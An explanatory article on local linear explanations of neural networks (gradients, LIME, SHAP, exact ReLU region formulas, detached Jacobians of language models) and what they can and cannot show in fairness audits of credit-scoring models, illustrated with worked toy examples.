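# Local linear explanations of neural network predictions and their use in attribution and fairness auditing

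## What a local linear explanation is and what a fairness audit asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a body of examples. Lenders and insurers use trained networks to score people. A large network has too many weights for anyone to inspect, and a single weight seldom means anything on its own. A local linear explanation instead replaces the network, near one input, with a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. For a loan applicant, the sum might be "score = 0.8 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.1". Each coefficient is the change in the score when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

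The linear formula matches the network exactly over a whole region of inputs for one large family of networks, and is an approximation for others. Fairness auditors are interested in such formulas because a coefficient on sex or race looks like direct evidence of discrimination. Whether it is evidence depends on how far from the input being explained the formula holds, and on what the auditor means by discrimination.

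### A credit network with two hidden units

A feedforward network passes its inputs through a series of layers without loops. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without the ReLU, each output of the network would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with the same weights and constant for every input.

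The following network is small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs are an applicant's income x, on a scale where zero marks a low income and negative values are possible, and a protected attribute a, which is 0 or 1. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy forbids certain decisions to depend. The network has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x)

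h2 = ReLU(a − 0.5)

score = h1 − 3 × h2

The lender approves an application when the score is above 0.

Applicant A has x = 1 and a = 0. The first unit receives 1 and outputs 1, and the second receives −0.5 and outputs 0. The score is 1, so the lender approves. The second unit contributes nothing for A, so the network reduces to "score = x" there.

Applicant B has the same income, x = 1, but a = 1. The second unit receives 0.5 and passes it on, so the score is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 and the lender refuses. With both units active, the network computes score = x − 3(a − 0.5) = x − 3a + 1.5.

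These two formulas are local linear models of the same network. What separates them is the activation pattern, the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input. A's pattern is on/off and B's is on/on. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and what remains is ordinary linear arithmetic (a product of matrices does the same job for networks of any depth). With two hidden units there are four possible patterns, and in this network all four occur:

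| Pattern (h1/h2) | Inputs that produce it | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|
| on/off | x > 0, a ≤ 0.5 | score = x |
| on/on | x > 0, a > 0.5 | score = x − 3a + 1.5 |
| off/off | x ≤ 0, a ≤ 0.5 | score = 0 |
| off/on | x ≤ 0, a > 0.5 | score = −3a + 1.5 |

Each row describes a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes the same linear formula. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, while other papers merge neighbouring patterns that yield the same formula. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. They give an example with two inputs and six hidden units that has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. In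 one part of that example, a hidden unit switches on but feeds only into a unit that stays off, so the pattern changes but the formula does not. These differences mostly don't matter to an auditor, because each pattern determines a single formula, even if two patterns sometimes share one. In the credit network, all four formulas differ.

The coefficients of a local linear model are the entries of the gradient, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. A's gradient is 1 for income and 0 for the protected attribute, and B's is 1 and −3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, give the rule for computing these slopes: working backwards from the output, a slope passes through a ReLU unit if the unit's input is positive, and becomes zero otherwise. The only route from a to the score runs through h2, with a weight of −3. Because h2 is on for B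 and off for A, a has a coefficient of −3 in B's formula and does not appear in A's.

### From gradients to LIME and SHAP

Before the current generation of deep networks, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using gradients to explain individual predictions from classifiers in general. Most earlier methods ranked features once for an entire dataset. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the predicted probability, and the entry's size shows by how much.

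Their best argument for local explanations came from chemistry. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict which ones cause genetic mutations, then computed gradients for 4,512 others. Of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic, nine had a positive influence on the prediction. In steroids, however, almost all the gradients for one of the nine, the epoxide group, were slightly negative. This matches an established finding that steroids are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides. A global ranking would have listed epoxides as dangerous without showing the exception for steroids.

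Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers. Near a given image, they approximated the score for a class by a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its coefficients, and displayed the size of each coefficient as a "saliency map". The maps also helped locate objects. In a 2013 competition, this localization method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained the network without any object positions.

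Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) removed that requirement with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. This formula is a surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

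A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one contribution for each feature. They set three conditions for the contributions, including that the constant and the contributions add up to the model's output, and proved that only one set of contributions meets all three. These are the Shapley values, which game theorists had devised to divide a joint payoff among players, and the resulting method is SHAP.

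Such numbers are called attributions, and they score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is a property of the model, and from causal effect, which is what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. They also show how much an attribution can depend on the reference input, which is the input a method compares with the one being explained. For example, if a model multiplies two features that both equal 1, a standard method credits each feature with half of the output when the reference input is (0, 0), but credits the second feature with all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Neither result is wrong, because they are comparisons with different reference inputs.

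Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, draw the harsher conclusion that attribution methods cannot all be measuring the same thing if they give very different answers to "which features matter?" They therefore treat an explanation as a statistic, like an average or a p-value, which is useful only when it is clear what human question it answers. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for fairness work, where several quite different questions share one name.

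### What an auditor may want to know

The simplest check is whether the model uses the protected attribute directly, taking it as an input and varying its output with it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines the corresponding standard, "fairness through unawareness", as leaving protected attributes out of the decision process. The credit network fails this standard because its second hidden unit serves only to lower the score of applicants with a = 1.

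Suppose the lender deletes that unit, so that score = h1. The model now meets the standard, but it may still disadvantage the same people. If members of the group with a = 1 earn less, perhaps because employers have discriminated against them, income carries information about group membership. A permitted feature that carries such information is called a proxy. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an imaginary car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone will overcharge them without recording their race.

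In a linear version of this example, Kusner and colleagues show that a model using both colour and race is fair by their definition, but a model using colour alone is not. The coefficient on race cancels the part of the colour signal that reflects race rather than driving. Since a nonzero coefficient on a protected attribute can be a correction, an auditor who treated every such coefficient as proof of discrimination would reject the fairer model.

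An audit may instead compare outcomes between groups. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. In lending, equality of opportunity requires this only among applicants who would repay. The original credit network approves applicants with a = 0 when x is above 0, and applicants with a = 1 when x is above 1.5. Its approval rates are equal only if the share of the first group above 0 matches the share of the second group above 1.5. That depends on how incomes are distributed in each group, which can't be determined from a formula for a single applicant.

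American law has also treated unequal outcomes as a separate matter. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes disparate-impact liability as covering lending practices that have discriminatory effects and lack a legitimate business justification. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published a rule on April 22, 2026 that removes this "effects test" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, starting on July 21. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports the bureau's position that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit such tests. Two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29. Whether a US lender needs to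 measure unequal outcomes may therefore depend on the statute, and the question is now in dispute for credit in general.

Finally, an auditor may ask whether a particular person would have received the same decision as a member of a different group. One approach is to require similar predictions for similar people, but someone has to define "similar". Kusner and colleagues propose counterfactual fairness, which replaces the similarity measure with a causal model, a set of equations describing which characteristics influence which others. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its probability distribution for that person stays the same when the protected attribute changes and everything it influences changes accordingly.

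Suppose, for the credit network, that income follows x = u − 0.4a, where u stands for background factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Applicant A has x = 1 and a = 0. To calculate what A's score would be if a were 1, the auditor first infers that u = 1, then sets a to 1 while holding u fixed, and finally recomputes income and the score. Income falls to 0.6 and the score to 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. This hypothetical version of A differs from applicant B, whose income is 1. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) makes the general point that changing the protected attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual person, because other attributes may change as a result.

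The network can still fail the counterfactual test after the second hidden unit is deleted. Under the same equation, an applicant with x = 0.3 and a = 0 has a counterfactual income of −0.1. The reduced network approves the real applicant with a score of 0.3 and refuses the counterfactual one with a score of 0, even though a is not one of its inputs. The test's main weakness is that its result depends on the equation. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a causal model is a strong assumption, and an auditor who replaced 0.4 with 0.1 would find no change of decision for this applicant. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also points out that passing the test does not guarantee equal treatment of groups.

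### When a correct formula explains the model

A local linear model is most relevant to direct use, though even there its formula can be misleading. It contains no information about how income relates to group membership, how incomes are distributed or what causes what, so an auditor has to get that information elsewhere.

For example, the formula "score = x" is exactly right for applicant A and for everyone else with a positive income and a = 0, and its coefficient on the protected attribute is zero. An auditor who took it for a description of the lender's policy would conclude that the attribute plays no part, yet the lender refuses B, who differs from A only in that attribute. Sarpong and Commey describe the general problem that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the model is locally flat. Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed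 zero gradients in 2009 and suggested using second derivatives, which measure curvature, but they conceded that this fails where the model is completely flat. A is such a case, because changing a has no effect on the score until a passes 0.5.

Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input, and warned that features important there may not be important overall, and vice versa. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) specifies what counts as near by treating an explanation as a simple function together with the region it covers. People can trust the explanation only if the function approximates the model throughout that region, and even then the explanation may mislead in other ways.

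A's formula meets the condition perfectly, but the region where it holds excludes everyone with a = 1, the people with whom the auditor needs to compare A. Faithfulness at one input therefore does not by itself establish that a formula explains the model's behaviour. The auditor also has to know where the formula stops holding and whether the comparison crosses that boundary.

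## Deriving the exact linear model from an activation pattern

An applicant's activation pattern determines which linear formula applies to them and where that formula stops holding. An auditor with the network's weights can calculate both by multiplying matrices, without fitting or sampling anything.

### From masked weights to a linear formula

In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer multiplies the input features, written as a column of numbers x, by a weight matrix W1 that has one row for each hidden unit. It then adds a column of biases b1. The result, z1 = W1x + b1, lists the input to each unit's ReLU.

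For one particular input, applying the ReLU to z1 has the same effect as multiplying z1 by a diagonal matrix, D1. This matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on, a 0 for every unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. The second layer has its own mask, D2, and the output layer has no ReLU:

z1 = W1x + b1

z2 = W2D1z1 + b2

output = W3D2z2 + b3

Substituting each line into the next gives

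output = (W3D2W2D1W1)x + (W3D2W2D1b1 + W3D2b2 + b3)

The first bracket contains the coefficients and the second is the intercept. Each bias is multiplied by the masks and weights between it and the output, so the bias of a unit that is off contributes nothing. Inputs with the same D1 and D2 have the same coefficients and intercept. Additional layers only add more factors.

The credit network has one hidden layer, and each unit takes one feature as input, so W1 is the identity matrix. The biases are 0 and −0.5, and the output weights are 1 and −3. Both units are active for applicant B, so the coefficients are 1 and −3 and the intercept is (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5. For applicant A, the mask removes the second unit and its bias, leaving "score = x".

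Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a small example with two hidden layers. Written out, it is

u1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

u2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)

v = ReLU(u1 − u2 + 2)

y = v − 1

At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 4, the hidden units output 3, 1 and 4, and y is 3. All three units are on, so the masks remove nothing and the formula is y = (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 − 1 = −2x1 + 5. x2 cancels because it raises u1 and u2 equally and v subtracts u2 from u1.

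*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for activation functions that shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so the zeros in the masks become small slopes. The paper also covers convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and batch normalisation (which rescales values by fixed amounts after training). Smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are curved everywhere, so they have no linear regions. A transformer has an exact formula only if its nonlinear parts are held fixed at their values for one input.

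### The inequalities that bound a region

The same substitution works for any hidden unit. As long as the activation pattern of the earlier layers stays fixed, the unit's input is a linear formula in x. The unit is on where that formula is positive and off where it is zero or negative, so each unit contributes one inequality. Each inequality restricts x to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all the inequalities. It is convex, meaning that if two applicants lie in it, so does every input on the straight line between them.

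In Lim and colleagues' example, the region around (1, 4) has three inequalities:

x2 − x1 > 0

x1 + x2 − 4 > 0

−2x1 + 6 > 0

The third comes from v, whose input is −2x1 + 6 when both first-layer units are on. When u1 is off and u2 is on, v switches at −x1 − x2 + 6 = 0. The two lines meet at (3, 3), on the boundary where u1 switches. A unit's boundary can therefore bend where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

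An auditor can also use these inequalities to calculate how far a feature can change before the formula stops applying. Applicant A's second hidden unit receives a − 0.5, which is −0.5 at a = 0 and rises by 1 for each unit of a, so it reaches zero after a step of 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Changing a from 0 to 1 therefore leaves the region. In a larger network, the auditor does this division for every hidden unit and takes the smallest positive result.

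### OpenBox and the argument for consistency

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this derivation into a method called OpenBox. The method is meant to give explanations that are exact, meaning they describe what the network actually computes, and consistent, meaning similar inputs get similar explanations.

Their networks are classifiers that end with a softmax, a function that converts class scores into probabilities. The closed form (an explicit formula that needs no search) is softmax(Wx + b), where W and b are the coefficients and intercept from the masked product. A coefficient therefore describes the change in a class's score. The change in probability also depends on the other classes' scores. With two classes, only the difference between their rows of coefficients matters.

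OpenBox runs each training example through the network and records its activation pattern. When a pattern first appears, the method computes the pattern's linear formula and inequalities, then discards any redundant inequalities. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples because the method doesn't search for regions without data.

Exactness follows from the algebra. Explanations are consistent within a region because everyone in it has the same masks and therefore the same formula. LIME, by contrast, fits a new formula to fresh random perturbations of each input, so two nearly identical people can receive different coefficients.

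Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox and LIME on networks with ten hidden units that separated ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in 784-pixel images. They sampled 600 test images for each task. OpenBox reproduced every prediction. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the networks' for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it gave were outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting the pixels that OpenBox weighted most heavily to zero changed the networks' predictions more than doing the same with LIME's.

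To measure consistency, they compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. OpenBox scored 1 for about half of the images. The other half had a nearest neighbour in a different region, so the guarantee did not apply to them. LIME scored lower than OpenBox throughout.

This makes the guarantee weaker than the stated aim. In the credit network, with a = 0, an applicant with income 0.01 has an income coefficient of 1, and one with income −0.01 has a coefficient of 0. Their scores, 0.01 and 0, are almost identical. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously across a boundary, but its coefficients can jump. An exact method must reproduce that jump, so it cannot guarantee similar explanations for all similar people.

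### Reading the regions as groups of people

The same formula applies to everyone in a region, so an auditor can compare groups by comparing formulas. According to Lim and colleagues, Sudjianto and colleagues called this reduction of a network to its local formulas "unwrapping" in 2020.

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, derived these linear models for a network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The network had six hidden units and an accuracy of 77%, and the passengers fell into only three activation patterns. The first group was mixed, with a survival rate of 38%. The second contained only third-class men, about 4% of passengers, and the network predicted that all of them would die. The third consisted of first-class women, 16% of passengers, and the network predicted that all of them would survive. Age had the opposite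 effect in this last group, where being older raised the predicted chance of survival, and a single linear formula for all passengers would have hidden this reversal.

The gender coefficients are harder to interpret. The third group contains no men, so the data in that region include no example of the change its gender coefficient describes. The model also takes each passenger's title as an input, and "Mr" and "Mrs" carry much of the same information as gender. Picchiotti and Gori warn that the coefficients are not a simple measure of importance when inputs are highly correlated. A network with more weight on title and less on gender could make nearly the same predictions with a smaller gender coefficient.

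The grouping also depends on how the network was trained. In a simulation with a known logical rule, Picchiotti and Gori trained two networks with the same architecture. The one trained with a penalty on the activity of its units solved the task with three activation patterns. The other, trained without the penalty, also solved it but used eight, one for every combination of the three relevant features. Two lenders' models could therefore make the same decisions but sort applicants into different groups.

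### The intercept that gradient times input leaves out

A common method called gradient times input turns coefficients into attributions by multiplying each one by the value of its feature. For applicant B, income contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the protected attribute contributes −3 × 1 = −3. These add up to −2 rather than B's score of −0.5 because the attributions leave out the intercept, which is 1.5.

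Lim and colleagues compute the intercept of a linearised network as the output minus the coefficients times the input, which for B is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The intercept is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because it varies between applicants. A's intercept is 0, and the difference comes from the unit that takes the protected attribute as input. An auditor who dismisses the intercept as background would overstate how much that attribute lowered B's score.

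In this network, there is a good case for assigning the 1.5 to the protected attribute, because the bias belongs to h2, whose only input is that attribute. The attribute's contribution then becomes −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, which is the difference between B's score and A's. Most hidden units, however, take many features as input, and the algebra does not determine how to divide a unit's bias among them.

The size of the intercept also depends on how the data are coded. Suppose the lender records the protected attribute as −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, and adjusts the bias so that every score stays the same. B's formula becomes score = x − 3a, with no intercept, and gradient times input gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which equals B's score. The attribute's coefficient is still −3, but its attribution has halved. This happens because gradient times input implicitly compares the applicant with an input of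 all zeros, and recoding changes which attribute value zero represents.

Comparing two applicants in the same region avoids the problem because the intercept cancels. An applicant with x = 2 and a = 1 scores 0.5, which is 1 more than B, as the income coefficient predicts. This fails across a boundary. Going from A to B, the attribute coefficient at A predicts no change and the one at B predicts a fall of 3, but the score actually falls by 1.5 because the attribute has no effect over the first half of the step. The safest report therefore lists the intercept on its own line and uses the coefficients only for comparisons within the region.

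### Splitting the formula into paths

The masked product can also be written as a sum over paths. A path passes through one hidden unit in each layer, and its coefficient for a feature is the product of the weights along it. A path contributes only if all its units are active. Lim and colleagues also include the biases, and those of later layers are separate terms because they enter partway along a path.

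In their example, two paths are active at (1, 4). The path through u1 contributes x2 − x1, which is 3, and the path through u2 contributes −x1 − x2 + 4, which is −1. The remaining biases add 2 − 1 = 1, so the total is 3, the correct output. The full formula has no x2 term because the coefficients of x2 on the two paths, 1 and −1, cancel.

Lim and colleagues argue that explanations should use only some of these paths. Their algorithm works backwards from the output and keeps the units that contribute most to raising the predicted class above the others. At (1, 4), u1 has an importance of 0.953 and u2 has 0.269, so if only one unit is allowed per layer, the algorithm keeps the path through u1. They consider the resulting explanation clearer because the discarded path pushes towards the opposite class.

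Discarding paths is risky in an audit. If x2 were a protected attribute, the selected path would give it a coefficient of 1, although a small change in x2 has no effect on the output at that point. The full formula is correct for small changes, but it doesn't show that the zero comes from two effects cancelling, or that the cancellation is fragile. With x1 held at 1, u2 switches off when x2 falls to 3, and below that the formula is y = −x1 + x2 + 1, which gives x2 a coefficient of 1. Listing every active path would alert the auditor to this, but the list quickly becomes long. Three hidden layers of 32 units have 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 possible paths to each output.

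### How many regions a trained network has

A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, but most of them never occur because their inequalities contradict one another. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane and found 266 of its about 4.2 million conceivable patterns.

Geometry explains much of the gap. If a network has one hidden layer, each unit draws one flat boundary, and n boundaries can divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 64 units that is 2,081, compared with 2^64 patterns. With more input features the limit rises steeply. Wei and colleagues counted the actual regions of trained networks with one hidden layer, inside a box where every input lies between −1 and 1:

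| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

The last network divides the five-feature input box into over two million regions, each with its own linear formula. Wei and colleagues' datasets contained 200 points each, so almost all of these regions held no training example.

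Earlier work suggested that trained networks fall far short of their theoretical capacity. According to *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that the number of regions along a straight line through the input space tends to grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, under standard ways of setting the initial weights. Lines matter to auditors because changing one feature of one applicant moves along a line. Qi and colleagues proved that a line can cross at most (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)… regions in a ReLU network, where n1, n2, … are the widths of the hidden layers. For three layers of 32 units, the limit is 35,937. The trained networks they measured had far fewer regions along a line than the limit allows.

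They also found that the number of regions depends heavily on the training data. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a square. Before training, the networks had about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points had about 3,900, while those trained on 10,000 points had only 68 and had failed to form a useful decision boundary. Having few regions makes a network easier to describe, but it may also mean the network has learned very little.

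### How many people share a formula

An auditor usually cares more about how many real people a region contains than about its volume. This number varies greatly between networks. When Chu and colleagues trained their network to distinguish coats from pullovers, with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so the network was a single linear classifier for nearly all the data.

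They interpret this as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that one formula can separate the rest. The formula classified 89.4% of its images correctly, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression on the full training set. Even if logistic regression had misclassified all 126 of the images set aside, removing them would raise its accuracy only to about 86%, so most of the improvement must have come from better coefficients.

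In wider networks without such constraints, each person shares a formula with far fewer others. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports results for networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each compressed to ten numbers. With 7 units per layer, the images occupied about 1,220 regions, or roughly eight images per region. With 15 units they occupied about 7,430, and with 25 units about 9,540, so nearly every image had its own formula.

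The same happened with a table of medical measurements, which resembles a lender's data more closely. For 114 patients with 30 features each, the number of occupied regions in networks with 25 units per layer was 90% to 96% of the number of patients. OpenBox's argument for consistency still holds in these networks, but it establishes very little when a region contains only one person.

Neighbouring formulas might still be nearly the same, and an auditor could then merge them. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tests this by grouping regions whose coefficient matrices differ by less than a chosen proportion. Merging helped in the narrower networks, but at 50 units per layer almost every region had a distinct matrix. However, the test compares the outputs of the last hidden layer and ignores intercepts. Formulas for a single final score could be more alike, because many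 differences in the hidden layer may cancel or carry little weight.

### Why a complete list is feasible only for small networks

Computing one applicant's formula takes one pass through the network to find the pattern, followed by the matrix products. Listing every formula is harder because the number of on/off combinations doubles with every hidden unit. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that tries each hidden unit both on and off and writes down the resulting formula and inequalities. After each layer, the algorithm checks whether the inequalities still have a solution. If they don't, it skips every combination that builds on them.

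Wei and colleagues find the regions without trying all the combinations. They start in the region around one point, use linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities) to find which boundaries the region touches, and cross each one into the neighbouring region. They repeat this until no new regions appear, then subdivide each region using the next layer. They prove that the search covers everything except the boundaries themselves.

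Enumeration still has to visit every region, and in the worst case the number of regions grows like the layer width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. Wei and colleagues found 2,294,901 regions in a network with four inputs and four layers of 32 units. A lender's model may use 30 features, and with that many inputs, even a single hidden layer of 64 units can have up to about six and a half quintillion regions. Even a tiny fraction of those would be too many to list. Qi and colleagues count regions only within a bounded box because a global count quickly requires too much computation. Fairness proofs that cover every region therefore need ways to rule out many regions at once.

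Sampling applicants is a practical substitute, as OpenBox does with its training data. This gives exact formulas for the people in the sample, but guarantees nothing about rare combinations of features that nobody in the sample has. The model might treat a small group differently in those cases.

### When the coefficients are too many to read

An exact formula can still be hard to understand. In Chu and colleagues' unconstrained network for coats and pullovers, the 784 coefficients formed a cluttered picture. When the weights were constrained, the coefficients highlighted the collar and chest of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. This is encouraging for a lender still designing its model. An auditor of a model already in use cannot apply the constraints, because retraining would produce a different model from the one that made the decisions.

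With the derived model, that auditor can calculate exactly how the score responds to any change that stays within the applicant's region. The inequalities determine how large such a change can be, and the limit may be very small. The derivation also doesn't show whether a person can make sense of hundreds of coefficients, particularly when the next applicant has a different set.

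## Freezing the nonlinear parts of a language model

A language model predicts what comes after a given text, called the prompt. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A ReLU network computes one exact formula throughout each linear region, but most current language models are transformers, which have no such regions. To get a linear formula from a transformer, an auditor has to hold some of its parts constant. The formula can then match the model's output almost perfectly for one prompt but incorrectly predict how the output would change if the prompt changed.

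### Why a transformer is not piecewise linear

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feedforward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of running totals for each position. Three of the operations in this process are nonlinear.

Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. A common version divides by the square root of the mean of their squares. For the list (3, 4), this is about 3.54, and the result is (0.85, 1.13). The list (6, 8) gives the same result because the numbers and the divisor both double.

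Many models use a gate inside the MLP, such as Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, while Swish multiplies it by a number that changes whenever the input does.

Attention scores each pair of positions by multiplying two lists of numbers, a "query" from the position that receives information and a "key" from the position that supplies it. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The receiving position then gets a weighted average of the "values" at the other positions. Once normalisation is fixed, the values are linear in the residual stream, but the weights are still nonlinear.

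In all three cases, the output is the input times a multiplier that depends on the input. If an auditor records that multiplier for one prompt and holds it constant, only weighted sums remain. Unlike the masks in a ReLU network, these multipliers can change with any change in the prompt.

### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this idea to complete language models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, one for each combination of input and output number. Golden told the software that computes derivatives to treat the normalisation denominators, gates and attention weights as constants. This changes neither the model's weights nor its output. The result is the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each token:

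output = J1x1 + J2x2 + … + Jkxk

Here x1 to xk are the token embeddings, and the output is the vector the model uses to predict the next token. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The formula has no intercept because the linear layers in these models have no biases.

Golden tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error (the standard deviation of the mismatch divided by that of the output) was about 10^-6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-3 in 16-bit. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is almost certainly due to rounding.

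The ordinary Jacobian, which treats nothing as constant, failed to reproduce the output. A single Swish unit shows why. At z = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the formula 0.881 × z, which reproduces this output exactly but has a slope of 0.881, while the unit's true slope at this point is 1.091. Multiplying the true slope by 2 gives 2.182, which is higher than the actual output.

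If z rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true slope predicts, but the frozen formula predicts a rise of only 0.088. The frozen formula therefore matches the true output at the original z but has the wrong slope. Normalisation is a more extreme case, since doubling every number in the list leaves the true output unchanged but doubles the frozen one.

Golden states that the match holds only at the embeddings where the software computed the matrices, and that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away. The revised paper therefore calls the model "pointwise" linear. Golden adds that behaviour near these embeddings may matter less for language models, because real prompts consist of whole tokens and nobody needs to know about the points between them.

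That is a fair reply for someone studying a single prediction, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how changing one word in the prompt affects the output. The changed prompt has its own matrices, and the original prompt's matrices don't predict its output.

### What exact reproduction proves

Reproducing one output is much easier than it sounds. Take any nonzero input x and any output y, written as columns of numbers, and form the matrix

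M = y xᵀ / |x|²

where xᵀ is x written as a row and |x|² is the sum of its squared entries. Then Mx = y(xᵀx) / |x|² = y, because xᵀx equals |x|². If x is (1, 2) and y is (3, 1), for instance, M has the rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and multiplying it by x gives (3, 1). This works for every function, including one that picks its outputs at random, and M contains no information about how the function got from x to y.

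With several tokens, even more sets of matrices reproduce the output. An auditor could build such a matrix for the first token and set all the others to zero, or give every token an equal share of the output. Both choices reproduce the output perfectly but lead to different conclusions about which word mattered. An error of 10^-13 therefore confirms that Golden's software did the algebra correctly, but not that the attributions are right.

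The same objection applies to part of the paper's evidence about structure. Golden uses singular value decomposition to break each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, with a strength for each pair. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, measures how many directions matter. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single pair of directions accounted for nearly all of the total squared strength. When Golden translated the directions back into tokens for the Marin prompt, the input directions gave words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions gave likely next words such as "most" and "first".

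Golden interprets this as evidence that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But one would expect low rank and recognisable words even from a matrix that carries no information about the model's workings. The trivial matrix M, for example, has a stable rank of exactly 1, its input direction is the input token, and its output direction is the prediction.

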